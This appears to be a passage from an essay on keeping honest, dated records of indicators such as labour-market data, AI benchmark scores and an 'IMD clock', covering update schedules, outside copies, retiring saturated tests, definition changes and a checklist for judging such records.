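Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (10/22)*, goes through unemployment claims, payroll data, job adverts, hiring plans and other measures one at a time. In October, the number of people continuing to claim unemployment benefits reached its highest level since late August, and Berger called the small increase much more likely to be noise than the start of a real decline in the labour market. Because the measures are listed separately, readers who disagree can examine that series on its own. The list also shows how round-number thresholds can mislead, since a tiny revision to one week's figure ended a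 streak of new claims below 200,000 a week.

### Update dates and outside copies

An indicator usually needs updating when its source publishes new data. Checking a monthly series every day adds nothing, and checking it once a year could mean finding a real change eleven months late. If the series is noisy, a publisher can update it monthly but base the rating on an average of several months. For example, payroll growth averaged 47,000 a month from September to November 2026, much closer to its recent average than October's 144,000 or November's −6,000.

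Each scheduled update should produce a dated entry, even if it only confirms the previous rating. IMD's reasons for setting its clock at 18 minutes cover October 2025 to March 2026. Without a later entry marked "reviewed, no change", a reader in December 2026 can't tell whether IMD has reassessed the danger and kept the setting or hasn't reassessed it yet.

The organisation that produces the data is often best placed to explain it, but it shouldn't hold the only copy. The San Francisco Fed's *Revisions to Payroll Employment Gains in Historical Context* calculates the bureau's revisions from archived data sets, so the history would survive if the bureau's own table disappeared. An outside copy matters more if governments interfere with official statistics, and Berger thinks the risk of political tampering with American agencies is growing. An outside copy is even more important for figures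 from AI companies, which have a commercial interest in what the figures show and no tradition of publishing revisions.

Whoever sets the thresholds should also have no forecast at stake, because even an honest forecaster who keeps the record can find good reasons to treat a reading that contradicts their forecast as a special case.

### Retiring tests and changing definitions

When adding an AI test to the record, the publisher should choose the score above which the test will count as too easy. If the same model's score varies by two points from one run to the next, a limit of about 98% makes sense. Above that limit, the publisher should label an unchanged score "at ceiling" instead of "no change". The best score on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1 would have been labelled this way from June to November 2026.

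Before retiring a test, the publisher should run it and its replacement on the same models for a while. Suppose the leading model scores 97% on the old test and 30% on the new one. Readers need to see both scores to understand that the test became harder, because a single line falling from 97% to 30% may make them think AI got worse. The replacement needs to be ready early, because even ARC-AGI-3 lasted only about six months. Tests on which every model scores near zero should usually stay in the record, since those scores can rise quickly once they start rising.

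The same overlap helps prevent a change of definition from being mistaken for a real change. Suppose a survey finds that 18% of firms use AI to produce goods or services, then changes the question to cover any use of AI and finds 25%. Asking both questions in the month of the change would show how much of the seven-point rise came from the new wording. If the publisher can't collect both figures, it should start a new series and leave a visible break between the old series and the new one.

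Every definition, baseline and threshold should have a version number and a date, and any change should appear next to the readings it affects. IMD expects to update the clock's method regularly. If a new method changes the clock's reading, IMD could prevent confusion by also publishing the reading under the old method. Archived copies that the publisher cannot edit let outsiders check whether it has announced every change.

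### A checklist for judging someone else's record

- The record still lists every indicator it started with, or explains when and why the publisher dropped one.
- The publisher set each baseline and threshold before seeing the reading.
- Flat readings come with the smallest change that the measurement would probably have detected.
- Readers can see the level of each indicator as well as the change.
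- Forecasts from people on both sides have dates, and there is a date after which flat readings count against fast change.
- Figures remain available as first published, with every revision and change of definition.
- Someone with no stake in the answer holds a copy.
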